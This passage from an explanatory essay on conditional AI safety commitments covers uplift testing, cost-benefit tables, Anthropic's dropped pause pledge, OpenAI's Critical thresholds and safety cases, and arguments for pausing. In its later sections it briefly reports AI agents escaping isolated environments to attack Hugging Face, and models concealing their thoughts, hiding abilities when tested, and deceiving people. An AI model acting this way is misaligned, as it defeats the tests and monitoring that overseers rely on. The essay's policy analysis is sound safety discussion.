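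The ideal test would ask novices to build a real weapon, but that would be unsafe, so a company could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks that are about as hard but involve a harmless microbe. If 2 in 100 volunteers succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 14 in 100 succeed when they can also ask the model, the model has crossed the 10% line. The company then hires a red team, a group that tries to get the dangerous advice out of the model. If the red team succeeds, the company has to fix the model before releasing it. If the company's security is also too weak, it has to stop building such models until the security is good enough.

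Trials like this are slow and expensive, so most companies begin with written questions about biology and chemistry. A low score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, although the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the tripwire, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, and the model may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when the tests suggest a model is getting close.

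He doesn't think the method suits every risk. It works best for sudden disasters that people can prevent, and less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

### What each side has to believe about the test

The hypothetical ban in the threshold calculation cost $10 trillion and halved the risk of extinction. Suppose it now takes effect only if a $1 billion testing programme finds a stated danger. Let d be the share of extinctions that the tests would catch in time, and t the chance that they trigger the ban. The conditional ban is worth having when

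p × d × r × L > t × C + cost of testing.

In the table below, both people think the tests would catch 80% of extinctions in time, but they disagree about how likely the tests are to trigger the ban.

| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance that the tests trigger the ban | 1% | 40% |
| Value of banning now, after costs | −$7.8 trillion | $432 trillion |
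| Value of the conditional ban, after costs | $1.7 trillion | $350 trillion |
| Needed belief about the tests | They rarely raise false alarms | They give warning in time |

The sceptic should reject an immediate ban but accept the conditional one, because they expect to lose almost nothing by it. They would reject the conditional ban too if they thought the tests had more than about an 18% chance of triggering it. A sceptic who would dismiss any alarm as a mistake also has no reason to accept the rule. On these figures, an alarm would raise the sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 8%, but even a rise to 1%, the median sceptic's answer in the 2023 forecasting study, would be enough to justify the ban.

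The worried person should prefer the conditional ban to no ban even if the tests would catch only 1% of extinctions. But they should prefer it to an immediate ban only if the tests would miss fewer than about 1.4% of them, because waiting for an alarm saves them $6 trillion on average, while each percentage point of missed extinctions costs them $4.4 trillion. So they gain a great deal from the conditional ban if Congress won't pass an immediate one, but if Congress would, they should refuse the compromise unless the tests are nearly perfect. Karnofsky accepts that his framework probably can't be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent.

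### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. If the safeguards weren't ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

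The policy worked as intended at the first serious threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level, ASL-3, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that the requirement led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers, and that the costs were reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's announcement in 2023.

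On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause by itself. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports. The company's announcement gives three further reasons:

- The tests didn't give clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
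- The federal government had moved slowly on safety and was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels. A RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers calls that standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The new version instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish nonbinding safety goals, grade itself on them, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and by 8 July had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

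Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Their conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic did put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, even though it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. But it dropped the pause commitment before reaching the levels at which a pause was most likely to be expensive. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause releasing a company from its promise if a rival that didn't follow the rules was close to building more capable models. Such a clause makes the promise more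 honest, but the promise offers little protection if a rival is likely to trigger the clause.

Unclear test results are a bigger problem for the bargain between sceptics and worried people, because a sceptic who agreed to act on a positive result hasn't agreed to act on an unclear one. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its uncertainty about whether a model had done so was enough to justify its own extra safeguards, but gave others little reason to change their minds.

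### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold. The framework also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools and access, it could find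 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The finding meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

So a company can notice when a model reaches a threshold and respond, but an attack can come first. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had judged any model to be Critical. The isolated computing environments meant to contain the agents had failed, so a rule that took effect only at release would have come too late.

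OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules when Astra reached the threshold. It may have learned that the old rules were inadequate, but a company could also rewrite its rules to avoid an expensive obligation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

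OpenAI has since moved towards a stricter kind of rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

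OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now applies such rules. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

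A tripwire lets work continue until a test finds danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to explain why the work is safe before continuing. This requirement should reduce missed dangers, but sceptics have to accept reviews at every stage even if the danger never appears. A safety case also comes close to the advance approval that Dean Ball resisted in his debate with Max Tegmark, except that the company approves its own work.

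Outside evaluators could make that approval more credible. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules that cover disputes and conflicts of interest. If the evaluators can publish unfavourable findings, the company will find it harder to reinterpret a threshold quietly.

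### Demands that rise with the evidence

Policy demands can follow the same pattern without a formal tripwire. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains why his June call for binding tests went further than Anthropic's earlier requests. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help make weapons that could threaten millions of people, or might even threaten humanity by itself, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law could have burdened companies while missing the main risks.

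Anthropic therefore supported measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection on AI's effects on jobs. Legislators could later use what companies disclosed to write stricter rules. Amodei thinks the time for stricter rules has now come. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that AI could disrupt banks and essential infrastructure. He now wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its safety tests.

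A sceptic could reasonably accept that sequence, because the early measures imposed little burden and the more burdensome ones would come only after there was evidence for them. But Anthropic had planned to ask for more only when the risks became "more definite", and people can interpret that condition differently. Supporting the transparency laws did not commit anyone to the view that a model good at hacking would justify government control over releases. A numerical threshold would have left less room for argument, although Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that it might not have settled the matter.

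Amodei also worries that the first government responses are at least a year behind the technology. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in that time. If a legislature waits for evidence before it starts writing a rule, the time needed to pass the rule adds to any delay in getting the evidence. An if-then law passed in advance avoids the legislative delay, because officials could apply it as soon as a test result crossed the law's threshold.

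### Whether the evidence can arrive in time

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks waiting for the evidence is a mistake. A former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute who defends conditional company pauses, he puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the decisions of the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. He doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI safety that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

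His reason is that the companies have tested their safety plans only on models that remain below human level in important ways, though he accepted in an interview with Reed that the plans might work. Today, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects that once models pass human intelligence, they will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors, so a method that passes every test before that point could still fail afterward.

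In the threshold calculation, the hypothetical ban is worth about $1,100 trillion at Irving's estimate of a 50% risk. Good tests would trigger the ban at least half the time anyway, so waiting for them to do so saves at most about $5 trillion. Banning now is therefore better if the tests would miss more than about 0.5% of extinctions. No existing test of AI comes close to that reliability.

A model that recognises a test could also defeat it by hiding an ability or behaving better than usual. Irving lists four skills that an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other agents. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he says that the newest and most capable models increasingly conceal their thoughts. If so, good test results become less reassuring just as models become more dangerous. Testers can make it harder for a model to hide an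 ability by training a copy of it to do the dangerous task as well as possible, instead of simply asking it to do the task. This works better for measuring what a model can do than for predicting what it will do when nobody is watching.

People may also stop reacting when AI crosses a tripwire. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists tripwires that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. It is easy to pick tripwires in hindsight that AI has already crossed, and the absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that these were too strict. But the example shows how people can get used to behaviour they would once have treated as a reason to stop.

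Defenders of conditional rules have a partial answer to Irving. A tripwire can depend on something people can observe before there is proof that an AI is hostile, while they can still check a model's work, such as how much of a company's AI research the AI does without help. Amodei's waiting period is roughly like this, since it begins when a company has trained a much more capable model. An earlier trigger misses fewer disasters but raises more false alarms. The bargain leaves room for some of these, because the sceptic in the table expects a 1% chance of an alarm but could accept up to about 18%. Even an early trigger might not be reliable enough for Irving, though.

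The safeguards take time to build, so a company that takes its promise seriously has to start before it crosses the threshold. Karnofsky argues that some of this work would help even if people had chosen the wrong threshold. Strong protection against theft, for example, is useful against many threats. Such early work reduces the harm when evidence of a danger arrives late, but only for dangers that these precautions can stop.

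Competition is easier to deal with in principle, because a law can bind every company at once. OpenAI says it wants to work with Congress on mandatory national rules based on what models can do. It has also proposed that developers show their safeguards work at each of a series of agreed thresholds before going further. The checks would start with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. Those details would determine how much the rule costs and how much it protects people.

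A law would also have to state what happens when the tests give no clear answer, which was the usual result in Anthropic's biology tests. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, and even a sceptic might not mind, since they were mostly filters and better security. But a $10 trillion ban could take effect almost immediately if unclear results counted as evidence of danger, and might never take effect if they counted as evidence of safety. The sceptic and the worried person would then argue about how likely the danger is, which is the disagreement the conditional rule was supposed to avoid.
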